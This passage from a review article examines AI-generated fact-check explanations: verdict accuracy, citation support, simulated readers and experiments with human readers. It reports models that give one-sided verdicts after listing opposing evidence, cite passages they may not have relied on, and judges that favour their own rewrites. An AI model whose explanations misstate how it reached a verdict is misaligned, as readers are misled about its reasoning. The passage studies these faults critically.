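|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' | People | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
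| Journalists' | RoBERTa | 2.7 | 87.5 | 54.8 |
| General version | People | 53.6 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| General version | RoBERTa | 0.7 | 84.6 | 50.2 |
| Health version | People | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |
| Health version | RoBERTa | 2.5 | 84.0 | 62.4 |

The human and RoBERTa figures for strong global coherence are so far apart that they must measure different things. The questionnaire asked about an explanation's relevance to the claim, and a sentence can be relevant to a claim without entailing it.

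Kotonya and Toni consider the automatic test reliable for the other two properties, but note that a larger human study would have to confirm this. The table gives reasons to doubt the test. People found weak global coherence 12 points less often in the health version than in the general one, but RoBERTa's results for the two were almost the same. RoBERTa also rated the health version above the journalists' explanations for local coherence, whereas people rated the journalists' explanations higher. The human figures are doubtful too. They imply that a third of journalists' explanations contradict themselves, which seems unlikely, and the annotators gave the same answer only 54% to 66% of the time, depending on the type of question.

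In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) repeated the automatic tests on large language models. Llama-70B, given four worked examples, had the highest weak global coherence of any model they tried, at 94.3%. One false claim in the test set was that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert system for missing children during a government shutdown. Llama's entire explanation was one sentence saying that this had not happened. The explanation also counts as locally coherent, because a single sentence cannot contradict itself, but it leaves out why the claim is false. The states run the system, and only a federal webpage went offline.

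Zarharan and colleagues also had annotators assess 52 explanations from each of ten set-ups. For 77% of the explanations GPT-4 wrote without being given worked examples, annotators could infer the right verdict and found no missing or extra information. The same was true of only 25% of the journalists' explanations. However, the models wrote from a summary of each article, and annotators counted anything outside the claim and its context as a fault. They found this fault in half of the journalists' explanations. A journalist who had read more than the summary would be marked down for using that knowledge. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 kept to its source than that it explained better than journalists did.

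These models did better on almost every criterion when they had to decide the verdict and explain it together, with explanations averaging 94 words. When they were given the verdict in advance, they tended to summarise the article and averaged 123 words.

### How accurate the verdicts are

All these programs started from an article about the claim. A language model that works from retrieved evidence can handle a claim nobody has checked, but it also has to get the verdict right.

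In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested four recent models on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence that annotators had collected from the web as questions and answers. Its four verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. Xu provided the annotators' evidence, so the models did not have to search.

| Model | Correct when the evidence points one way (100 claims) | One-sided verdict when the evidence conflicts (150 claims) |
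|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 68% | 21% |

The last column counts "supported" and "refuted" verdicts on claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting. One such claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

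Xu's instructions favoured the conflicting label, giving it a detailed description and three worked examples. When Xu only named the four labels, all four models gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable. For example, "refuted" is a fair summary of the face mask evidence for most people, provided the explanation mentions the exception. Xu did not complete a planned human check of the labels, so the rates measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's annotators rather than confirmed mistakes.

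A model may also lose accuracy by being too strict about evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave 300 AVeriTeC claims to small open models. A version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters got 186 right, while one with 27 billion got 156, mainly because it declined to decide more often. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model answered that it had too little information. The smaller model treated the evidence as matching the claim, as the annotators had.

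Fact-checking is much harder when a model has to find the evidence in a large collection. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model, which got 65% of AVeriTeC claims right when it searched small collections built from the annotated evidence. Its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points across three datasets when it searched full collections of web pages or Wikipedia passages instead.

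A classifier can also have high overall accuracy while being biased towards calling claims false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared a GPT-based classifier with PolitiFact's verdicts. The classifier flagged 92.3% of the false and mostly false claims as misleading but cleared only 52.2% of the true and mostly true ones. Its overall accuracy was still about 89%, because about nine tenths of the claims in the sample were false. At the same rates, in a feed of 90 true items and 10 false ones, it would wrongly flag about 43 true items and correctly flag about 9 false ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary posts, because the true statements PolitiFact checks tend to sound doubtful, and a true statement can also be misleading.

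These studies don't show what the best current systems can do. Xu disabled or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, Pavlíček and colleagues used small models, and stronger ones are available. The figures do show that verdicts can be wrong even when people have gathered the evidence, so a good explanation can't rely on the verdict being right.

### Whether the cited passages support the text

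Language models can attach a citation to each statement, which should let readers check it. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) tested whether such citations are correct. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 100 political claims, along with the correct verdicts and numbered passages of evidence. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. GPT-4's explanation cited one passage to show that Facebook makes no such donations and another to show that the post was part of a long-running scam.

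Xing and colleagues then hid the citations to one passage and asked annotators which sentences should cite it. If people pick the same sentences as the model did, the citations are probably sound. The best F1 score for this match was 0.74, which GPT-4 reached when it chose its own evidence.

They also had GPT-4, instead of the annotators, check every citation. An explanation passed only if all its citations reached an F1 of 0.6. When people had selected the evidence, 31% of GPT-4's explanations passed, compared with 9% when GPT-4 had selected it.

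Part of that gap arises because GPT-4 selected about five passages per claim and people about three, so its explanations had more chances to fail. If each citation had been equally likely to pass in both cases, the extra passages alone would have lowered the pass rate from 31% to roughly 15%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from worse evidence or worse use of it.

The overall level of the pass rates is less certain because it varied with the annotator. The two rates were 66% and 35% with GPT-3.5, and 19% and 8% with Mistral. A correct citation can also fail the test, because when two passages make the same point, an annotator may reasonably connect a sentence with the wrong one. The models were also instructed to use every passage, which encourages them to cite some that add nothing.

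These were models from 2023. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives newer figures for systems that search the web and write research reports. In a 2025 test, the share of the time that cited pages supported the text ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 test on tasks taken from real use, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

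The figures are for research reports, not fact-checks, but they suggest how often a reader of fact-checks might encounter citation errors. If errors were independent, an explanation with four citations would have all four right 78% of the time at the higher 2025 rate and 37% at the lower one.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A model may cite the correct passage without having used it to reach its verdict. It could have learned the answer in training, then found a passage to match. To test for this, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotated evidence from all 300 claims and left only passages written for other claims on related topics. The models should usually have declined to give a verdict, but the 9-billion-parameter model still gave one on 43 claims and the 27-billion-parameter model on 21.

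Of the smaller model's 43 verdicts, 27 matched AVeriTeC's label, and 33 matched the verdict the model gave when it had the evidence. That is more agreement than random guessing would produce. The model may have already known the answers, or some of the leftover passages may have helped, but the experiment cannot separate these possibilities. If the model relied on memory, an explanation citing the passages would mislead readers about how it reached its verdicts, even though the verdicts were often right.

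In the same study, Pavlíček and colleagues also built a system in which models propose quotations for or against a claim, another model judges what each one shows, and ordinary code checks that the quotation exists and derives the verdict. They gave it the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" with the evidence removed. The system quoted a leftover passage about an unrelated news story, which attributed a statement to a prank website called React 365, and labelled the claim refuted. The quotation was plainly irrelevant, but a reader who checked it would find it word for word in the source.

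Verdicts also depend on the order of the passages, something no explanation would mention. When Pavlíček and colleagues asked the smaller model about each claim five times, changing only that order, it gave the same verdict every time for just 200 of the 300 claims.

Sometimes a model's reasons contradict its verdict. In a case from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. According to a sentence the model had found, the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The model wrote that the claim was refuted, then gave the verdict as "supported". An automatic check found no passage supporting this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A careful reader could have caught the mistake if the system had shown the model's reasoning beside its original verdict.

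Xu found that some models gave one-sided verdicts on claims for which they could identify conflicting evidence when asked. For each conflicting claim that had received a one-sided verdict, Xu asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of 44 claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, quoting evidence from each side. The other two models failed a check on whether this test worked for them. Xu acknowledges that the models may not have identified the conflict while reaching their verdicts.

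A further experiment reduces this doubt. Xu asked the models to list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave one-sided verdicts on 27 conflicting claims, and in 18 of these cases its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33 such verdicts, 23 of them after listing opposing evidence. An explanation that included only the evidence for the verdict could mislead readers even if every sentence were accurate. Including the full list would let them see that the verdict didn't reflect all the evidence.

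### Extraction, editing and generation compared

| | Extraction | Editing | Generation by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Good sentences that often don't connect | Higher readability scores, but some garbled passages | Consistently high |
| Fidelity | Exact wording, but missing context can turn a rumour into a fact | Can drop or reverse facts | Can misread evidence, leave out one side or cite the wrong passage |
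| Need for a human fact-check | Yes | Yes | Not in principle, though most tests used evidence that people had selected |
| Errors a lay reader can see | Loose references and repetition, but not a misleading choice of sentences | Broken grammar, unless a paraphrase has repaired it | Few, unless the reader opens the sources |

There is now little reason to edit extracted sentences. Like extraction, editing requires a finished fact-check, but it does not preserve the exact wording, and current language models write more fluently. When a fact-check exists, the practical choice is between copying sentences from it and having a language model summarise it.

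Fluency no longer helps readers tell good explanations from bad ones. Zarharan and colleagues left it out of their human evaluation because most leading models already wrote so well. Someone who reads an extract that begins with an unexplained "he" knows that something is missing, but if a fluent paragraph refuting the face mask claim leaves out the exception for lung patients, the reader can't tell from the text that the evidence included one.

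Readers seem to miss such errors. In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that people changed their judgements after a chatbot's fact-check even when it was wrong or inconclusive. Readers could guard against this by opening the sources, but that takes much of the time a short explanation is supposed to save.

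## Judgements by annotators and simulated readers

Word overlap and readability formulas cannot show whether a person can follow an explanation, so researchers also ask people. They usually recruit two or three annotators, who judge texts according to written instructions, for one or both of two tasks. The first is to rank several explanations of the same claim for qualities such as coverage, which mostly measures whether readers like an explanation. The second is to read an explanation without its verdict and guess the verdict, which measures whether readers can tell the verdict from the explanation.

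### Ranking explanations

Atanasova and colleagues had three annotators rank explanations of 40 political claims. For each claim, the annotators saw the journalist's justification, the joint model's extract and the separate model's extract, in random order and without being told which was which. They gave each text a rank from 1 (best) to 3, with ties allowed, on four criteria:

- Coverage: the text contains the important points and misses none.
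- Non-redundancy: nothing in it is repeated or irrelevant.
- Non-contradiction: nothing in it contradicts "the claim and the fact check".
- Overall quality.

The table gives the average ranks, so lower numbers are better. The last column measures how far the annotators agreed.

| | Human justification | Joint model | Separate model | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
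| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| Overall | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.03 | 0.32 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the annotators' disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and random ranking gives about 0. The best value, 0.32, means the annotators disagreed about two thirds as much as people ranking at random would. Atanasova and colleagues note that researchers usually look for values between 0.67 and 0.8, although standards vary. They suggest that ties and differences of a single rank lowered the agreement, and that the task may be too hard for people. To their credit, they published these figures, which they say comparable studies of summarisation leave out.

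The negative value for non-contradiction may come from the instructions, because an annotator who took them literally would penalise any explanation that refuted a false claim. One annotator did rank the journalists' justifications worst on this criterion, with an average of 2.18, while the other two ranked them best.

On overall quality, the joint model beat the separate model by 0.13 of a rank, although its ROUGE scores were slightly lower. Atanasova and colleagues infer from this that ROUGE may miss some of what an explanation conveys. That is probably true, but this result is weak evidence for it, partly because only two of the three annotators preferred the joint model overall. Also, if the gap between the two extracts' ranks typically varied by about one place from claim to claim, the standard error would be between 0.09 and 0.16, so chance could easily explain the difference. The coverage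 result is firmer because the gap was larger (0.21) and all three annotators favoured the joint model.

Coverage is also hard to judge without knowing what an explanation could have covered. Atanasova and colleagues do not say whether the annotators read the full ruling comments. Annotators who hadn't read them could notice a missing point only when one of the other two texts mentioned it.

### Guessing the verdict from the explanation

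For the second task, Atanasova and colleagues showed annotators a claim with one explanation and asked for a verdict, first as true or false and then as one of PolitiFact's six labels. Annotators could also answer that the explanation gave too little information. Two people judged each explanation. The table shows the results for the true-or-false verdicts.

| | Human justification | Joint model | Separate model |
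|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the correct verdict | 40% | 30% | 24% |
| Both chose the wrong verdict | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| Both found the information insufficient | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| They disagreed | 47% | 43% | 40% |

The figures in the first row look poor, since two people tossing coins would both be right 25% of the time. But when both annotators committed to the same verdict, that verdict was correct for 86% of the justifications, 77% of the joint model's extracts and 68% of the separate model's. All three kinds of explanation therefore seem to convey something about the verdict, and the journalists' convey the most.

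The advantage of the joint model over the separate model is less certain. The published percentages match counts out of 80 extracts of each kind, so the comparison is 24 extracts against 19. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, slightly more than the difference.

Annotators agreed least about the human justifications. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for them, 0.35 for the joint model's extracts and 0.40 for the separate model's. Higher agreement does not imply higher quality, because annotators also agree when they all find a text uninformative. This accounts for much of the agreement about the separate model's extracts.

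Mixed verdicts may also have made the justifications look worse. PolitiFact rates many claims Half True or Barely True, and a clear explanation of such a claim gives readers grounds for calling it either true or false, so annotators may disagree even when the explanation has worked. Letting them use all six labels did not solve the problem. According to Atanasova's thesis, both annotators chose the correct label for only 21% of the justifications, 16% of the joint model's extracts and 14% of the separate model's, and they disagreed about 68% of the justifications. The boundary between labels such as Barely True and False depends on PolitiFact's conventions as well as on the facts, and readers cannot learn those conventions from four sentences about the facts.

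### Whether editing helped annotators

Jolly and colleagues used both tasks to compare extracts with the versions their program had edited and paraphrased. Two annotators with a university-level education in English worked on each dataset. In the guessing task, each annotator judged 30 explanations of each kind.

| Claims and annotator | Explanation | Right | Wrong | Insufficient | Right, excluding "insufficient" | Right, out of 30 |
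|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, first | Extract | 20 | 5 | 5 | 80% | 67% |
| | Edited | 14 | 7 | 9 | 67% | 47% |
| Political, second | Extract | 11 | 14 | 5 | 44% | 37% |
| | Edited | 13 | 10 | 7 | 57% | 43% |
| Health, first | Extract | 15 | 15 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| | Edited | 12 | 18 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Health, second | Extract | 21 | 9 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| | Edited | 21 | 9 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

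Jolly and colleagues report that the first annotator gave the correct label for 80% of the political extracts. This is 20 out of 25, because they left out the five extracts that the annotator found insufficient. An explanation that doesn't let a reader reach a verdict has failed, so 20 out of 30, or 67%, is the fairer figure. If insufficient extracts were left out, a set with one correct label and 29 insufficient extracts would score 100%. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 67% is wide, from roughly 49% to 81%.

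They conclude that the edited explanations were the most useful for predicting the correct label, but the counts don't support this. Only one of the four comparisons favours the edited versions, by 13 to 11. Overall, the annotators guessed the label correctly for 67 of 120 extracts and 60 of 120 edited explanations. Chance could account for a gap of this size, so the best conclusion is that editing produced no clear gain and may have done slight harm. The annotators also found 16 of the edited political explanations insufficient, compared with 10 of the extracts, as we would expect if editing sometimes removed the deciding fact.

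Accuracy on the political claims differed more between the two annotators than between the two kinds of text. Given the same extracts, one annotator was right 20 times and the other 11 times. A study with two annotators can therefore get quite different results depending on who they are.

The health results show that readers can feel sufficiently informed and still judge claims poorly. Neither annotator ever chose "insufficient", and Jolly and colleagues write that both found every explanation useful for the task. But the first annotator judged only half of the claims correctly from the extracts and 40% from the edited versions. Just over half of all claims in PUBHEALTH are true, so someone who answered "true" every time would probably have done about as well. The scoring may partly explain the low accuracy, because PUBHEALTH has a fourth verdict, "mixture", and Jolly and colleagues do not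 explain which answer counted as correct for it.

In the ranking task, annotators saw 40 claims from each dataset, each with its verdict and both versions. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each annotator preferred each version. The rest are ties.

| | Political, first: extract / edited | Political, second | Health, first | Health, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 43 / 0 | 40 / 5 | 28 / 60 | 23 / 20 |
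| Non-redundancy | 10 / 88 | 8 / 10 | 10 / 83 | 8 / 75 |
| Non-contradiction | 33 / 5 | 10 / 8 | 8 / 10 | 20 / 15 |
| Fluency | 40 / 58 | 78 / 15 | 35 / 53 | 20 / 73 |
| Overall | 58 / 43 | 63 / 15 | 35 / 63 | 25 / 68 |

The 2021 version of the paper labels the last row "Fluency" by mistake, and Atanasova's thesis, which reprints the study, corrects it to "Overall".

In the journal version, Jolly and colleagues state that this evaluation confirms better fluency and conciseness. It does for health claims, but for political claims the two annotators disagreed about fluency, with one favouring the extracts by five to one. Both preferred the extracts overall. All the annotators found the edited versions at least slightly less redundant, as one would expect of shorter texts.

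The first health annotator preferred the edited versions for coverage too, by 60% to 28%. This is strange, because the program worked only from the extract. Perhaps the important points were easier to find in the shorter text. Or fluent text may simply seem more informative, in which case coverage ratings partly reflect style.

### What a correct guess does and does not require

A high score on the guessing task would show that an explanation is understandable and makes its verdict clear. That is useful to know because many extracts failed to do this. But no one in either study guessed from the claim alone, and people can often tell that a claim is false before they read an explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, unaided readers judged between 49% and 61% of claims correctly. Without a similar baseline for these claims, we can't tell how many of the correct guesses were due to the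 explanations.

Annotators were also told to infer the verdict from the explanation, so their best strategy was to accept whatever it implied. Neither study deliberately included wrong verdicts, so neither could reveal overreliance.

Annotators also differ from ordinary readers in their motives. Someone who has already shared a claim, or who dislikes the politician it accuses, may understand an explanation well enough to score full marks on the guessing task and still reject it.

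### Language models as readers

Small panels leave wide margins of error and large ones are expensive, so some researchers now use language models to simulate readers. One of the most elaborate examples is PERPL (Personalized Explanation Rewriting via Preference Learning), the system from *Same Verdict, Different Readers* that adapts explanations to individual readers. It learns what different readers prefer entirely from simulated readers.

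The researchers started with claims from three fact-checking datasets, keeping only those with a clear verdict of supported or refuted. For each claim, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote four explanations:

- Direct: the verdict comes first, with only the shortest sufficient support.
- Evidence-led: the text goes through the sources, what each one found and how this bears on the claim.
- Reasoning-led: the text starts from the disputed point and explains why the findings lead to the conclusion.
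- Plain-language: the text uses everyday words and manageable sentences throughout.

A second model checked that all four versions were faithful to the evidence and clearly different in style. After up to two rounds of revision, 2,080 claims had four acceptable versions.

The researchers then created ten personas per claim by randomly combining age, gender, education, interests, how often the person follows the news, and three habits of mind: a preference for deliberation, a preference for intuition, and openness to evidence against one's own views. They gave another model, Qwen3.8-27B, a persona, the claim, the verdict and the four explanations, and asked it to choose the explanation that this reader would prefer.

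Language models tend to favour options in certain positions, so the researchers repeated each choice with the explanations in four different orders. They kept an explanation only if the model picked it at least three times and also preferred it to the original explanation in both possible orders. Finally, they looked for pairs of personas with opposite preferences between the same two texts, because a text that everyone likes doesn't show how readers differ.

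They used these choices to train a small model with 4 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate the preferred explanations and to tell apart the personas with opposite tastes. It then wrote new explanations, which simulated readers compared in pairs, and further training made the model more likely to produce the winners. This second stage let it move beyond the four original styles.

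The researchers tested the order effect on 30 claims with three personas each, and the results show why the repetition was necessary. With a single choice per comparison, the same persona chose a different text in 41% of cases when only the order of the texts changed. Two different personas made different choices in 34% of cases, so changing the order affected the choice about as much as changing the persona.

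Requiring three out of four choices to match reduced the effect of order but did not eliminate it. This rule kept 77% of the choices, and 71% of those stayed the same when the order changed once more. Requiring all four to match raised that 71% to 82% but left only 31% of the cases to train on.

### Preference and fidelity

For the final test, PERPL and eight general language models each rewrote explanations of 271 new claims for ten personas, producing 2,710 rewrites per system. Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash then judged the rewrites. Each checked them against the evidence, and the majority decided. Each also played the intended reader and compared the rewrite with the original. A rewrite won only if the judge preferred it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. The table shows some of the results.

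| Rewriting system | Faithful to the evidence | Wins, Qwen as reader | Wins, GPT as reader | Wins, GLM as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (PERPL's base model, untrained) | 74% | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98% | 74% | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 78% | 97% | 82% |
| PERPL | 96% | 90% | 95% | 85% |

The researchers conclude that judges do not necessarily prefer the more faithful rewrites. Two of the three judges chose the rewrite over the original more often when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it than when GPT-6 Astra did, although about one in six of Sonnet's rewrites failed the fidelity check, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of Astra's.

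The researchers also report how many rewrites were both faithful and preferred, so we can compare faithful rewrites with unfaithful ones. With Qwen as the reader, 85% of Sonnet's faithful rewrites beat the original, as did 88% of its unfaithful ones. For the untrained base model, the figures were 70% and 71%. The simulated readers seem to have preferred unfaithful rewrites to the originals about as often as faithful ones. This makes sense because they saw the claim, the verdict and the explanations but not the evidence.

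Training a system on such preferences could therefore make its explanations less accurate. In one variant of PERPL, the researchers used only the most preferred of the new rewrites for training instead of up to two. This variant had a higher win rate than the full system (91% against 90%, with Qwen as the reader), but its fidelity was 88% instead of 93%. (These figures come from a single fidelity judge, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

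The judges may also favour their own rewrites and those of related models. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred its own rewrites to the originals 92% of the time, whereas the other two judges preferred them 74% and 71% of the time. It showed a similar preference for GPT-6 Astra's rewrites. For Claude Sonnet 5, which is unrelated to any of the judges, the three differed by only three points. Thousands of comparisons make the averages precise, but they don't correct a judge's consistent bias.

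PERPL adapts its texts to personas in a way that other models can detect. When the judge models compared a rewrite for the right persona with one for the most dissimilar persona, they preferred the right one 53% to 70% of the time and the wrong one 9% to 17% of the time. In most other cases they had no consistent preference. But this may only mean that the models share the same stereotypes about, say, intuitive people. The researchers did not test any real readers, and they leave collecting human preferences to future work.

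The simulated readers also lack the mistaken beliefs that make correction difficult. The model must not assume that the reader believes or disbelieves the claim, and must judge which explanation would best help this reader "understand and accept" the conclusion. The prompt includes the dataset's verdict, and the model is told not to repeat the fact-check, so a simulated reader has no reason to look for a wrong verdict.

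Readers may not prefer the explanation that best helps them judge a claim. One of PERPL's examples concerns the claim that carbon dioxide is not a problem because the Earth has more than enough plant life to absorb it. For a persona with a strong preference for deliberation, PERPL generated two paragraphs explaining that natural sinks are not keeping pace with emissions and that the evidence did not quantify how much they can absorb. For an intuitive persona with little interest in deliberation, it generated the word "Refuted" and one supporting sentence, which did not mention this gap in the evidence. Real readers like the second persona may well prefer the short version, but it gives them less information with which to question the verdict, and they are already the least inclined to question it.

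## Experiments on whether readers judge claims better

To find out whether explanations help people judge claims, researchers have to compare readers who get them with readers who don't. A comparison group that sees only the claim shows whether the system as a whole helps. A group that also sees the verdict shows what the explanation adds to it, and a group that sees the evidence shows whether a short explanation can replace reading the sources.

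### Explanations compared with source passages

Si and colleagues compared showing readers an explanation with showing them the claim alone or the evidence. They took 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool others. For each claim, a search program retrieved ten Wikipedia paragraphs. In July and August 2023, the researchers gave these paragraphs to GPT-3.5 and asked it to explain briefly whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

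Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of which were true. They were split into five groups of 16, and each group saw something different.

| What readers saw | Correct overall | Correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
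| Explanations for both sides | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Explanation and passages | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Explanations and passages raised accuracy by about the same amount, but readers with explanations needed less than half the time. The passages came to almost 1,900 words per claim, too many to read carefully in the two and a half minutes readers spent. Explanations therefore helped about as much as skimming the passages with keywords highlighted, and most people would probably skim the passages too.

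When the explanation was wrong, readers did worse than chance. When asked for their reasons, many wrote that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything suspicious.

When readers rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that they noticed it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, which is good for accuracy, but readers would then less often have the clue they relied on most.

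Readers also rejected right explanations, usually because of a guess or something they thought they knew. One accepted a false claim about a music room for well-behaved prisoners at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour. Because of such mistakes, readers who considered the explanations were right 74% of the time, while copying GPT-3.5's verdict every time would have made them right about 78% of the time.

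### How accurate the model has to be

Whether explanations or passages serve readers better depends on how often the model is right. If this share is p, the table implies:

accuracy with explanations = 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

accuracy with passages = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

Explanations raise readers' accuracy by 8 percentage points on claims the model gets right and lower it by 19 points on claims it gets wrong. If p is the share of claims the model gets right, the gain and loss cancel out when 0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), so p = 0.19/0.27, or about 70%.

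| Model's verdict is right | Readers with explanations | Readers with passages | Copying the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 69% | 60% |
| 78% | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 77% | 90% |
| 95% | 84% | 78% | 95% |

The 70% break-even figure is very rough because, with 16 readers per group, the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points. The break-even would be 86% if the gain were 3 points and 59% if it were 13.

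The calculation also assumes that the model's accuracy doesn't affect how readers respond to right and wrong explanations. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. People who use a system that is nearly always right may stop checking it, and a better model may write more convincing explanations for its mistakes. If readers caught only 10% of the wrong verdicts instead of 35%, explanations would need to be right about 85% of the time to match passages. The claims a better model gets wrong may also be harder for people, and better search would also help people who read passages.

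Xu's tests showed that most current models are above 70% accuracy when people have gathered the evidence for them, though several are not above 85%. On these numbers, explanations now have the advantage on average, and they also save time. The last column of the table gives less support to the hope that explanations will help readers think for themselves. With a model that is right 90% of the time, readers would misjudge about 18 claims in 100, 12 of them because they rejected a correct explanation. The more accurate the model, the more readers lose by using their own judgement, unless the explanation helps them tell when to use it.

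A wrong explanation also pushes all its readers towards the same mistake, whereas people who skim passages make different mistakes. Average accuracy doesn't capture this difference, which would matter on a platform where millions of people see the same text.

### News headlines with an older and a newer model

In Si and colleagues' data, a model had to be right only about 35% of the time for its explanations to help readers more than seeing the claim alone, so even a poor model should help readers who would otherwise have nothing. A much larger experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024), did not support this. It involved 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said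 whether they would share it. The groups were separate because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

In a March 2023 experiment, some participants saw 40 headlines, 20 true and 20 false, and others saw the same headlines with an answer from ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the false headlines false and gave unsure answers for the other two. It labelled only three of the true headlines true and four false, and gave unsure answers for the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, counts every unsure answer as wrong and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%.

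These answers did not improve discernment. Discernment in belief was 4.5 percentage points lower with ChatGPT's answers than without them (95% confidence interval −10 to +0.9), and discernment in sharing differed by less than half a point. The answers did harm when ChatGPT was wrong or unsure. Belief in true headlines that it had called false fell by 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9. Its correct answers on the other 18 false headlines did not significantly reduce belief in them.

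Human fact-checks did much better, raising discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing. The researchers didn't tell participants who had written the fact-checks, so this doesn't show that readers prefer human authors. The human texts were always right, began with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues collected these responses a year later, at reviewers' request, so participants were not randomly assigned to human or ChatGPT fact-checks. Most of the benefit came from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT had mostly been unsure about.

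A newer model with web search is right far more often. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, question a chatbot about each one, and rate them again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 and gave a verdict, an answer of under 300 words and at least three sources. One used left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning perspective, while the other used right-leaning outlets and took a right-leaning perspective. They labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true.

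| Average change in trust | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrong verdict | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrong verdict | +0.45 | +0.27 |

By the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that gives the correct verdict 85% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise would raise trust in true headlines by about 0.65 points and lower trust in false ones by about 0.60. That is a substantial gain in discernment, even though a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. The chatbot's politics made little difference.

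The true gain is probably smaller. He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from a second look or from people trying to be consistent with what they had just read. The chatbots also had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots could often find an existing fact-check, which they could not do for a new rumour.

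### What the reasons add to a bare verdict

Readers of GPT-5.1's fact-checks saw a verdict, reasons and sources together, so the verdict alone could have caused the changes in trust. Danry and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of verdicts, and found that explanations strengthened the effect of wrong verdicts by more than 40%. Studies that used mostly correct verdicts have found smaller effects from explanations.

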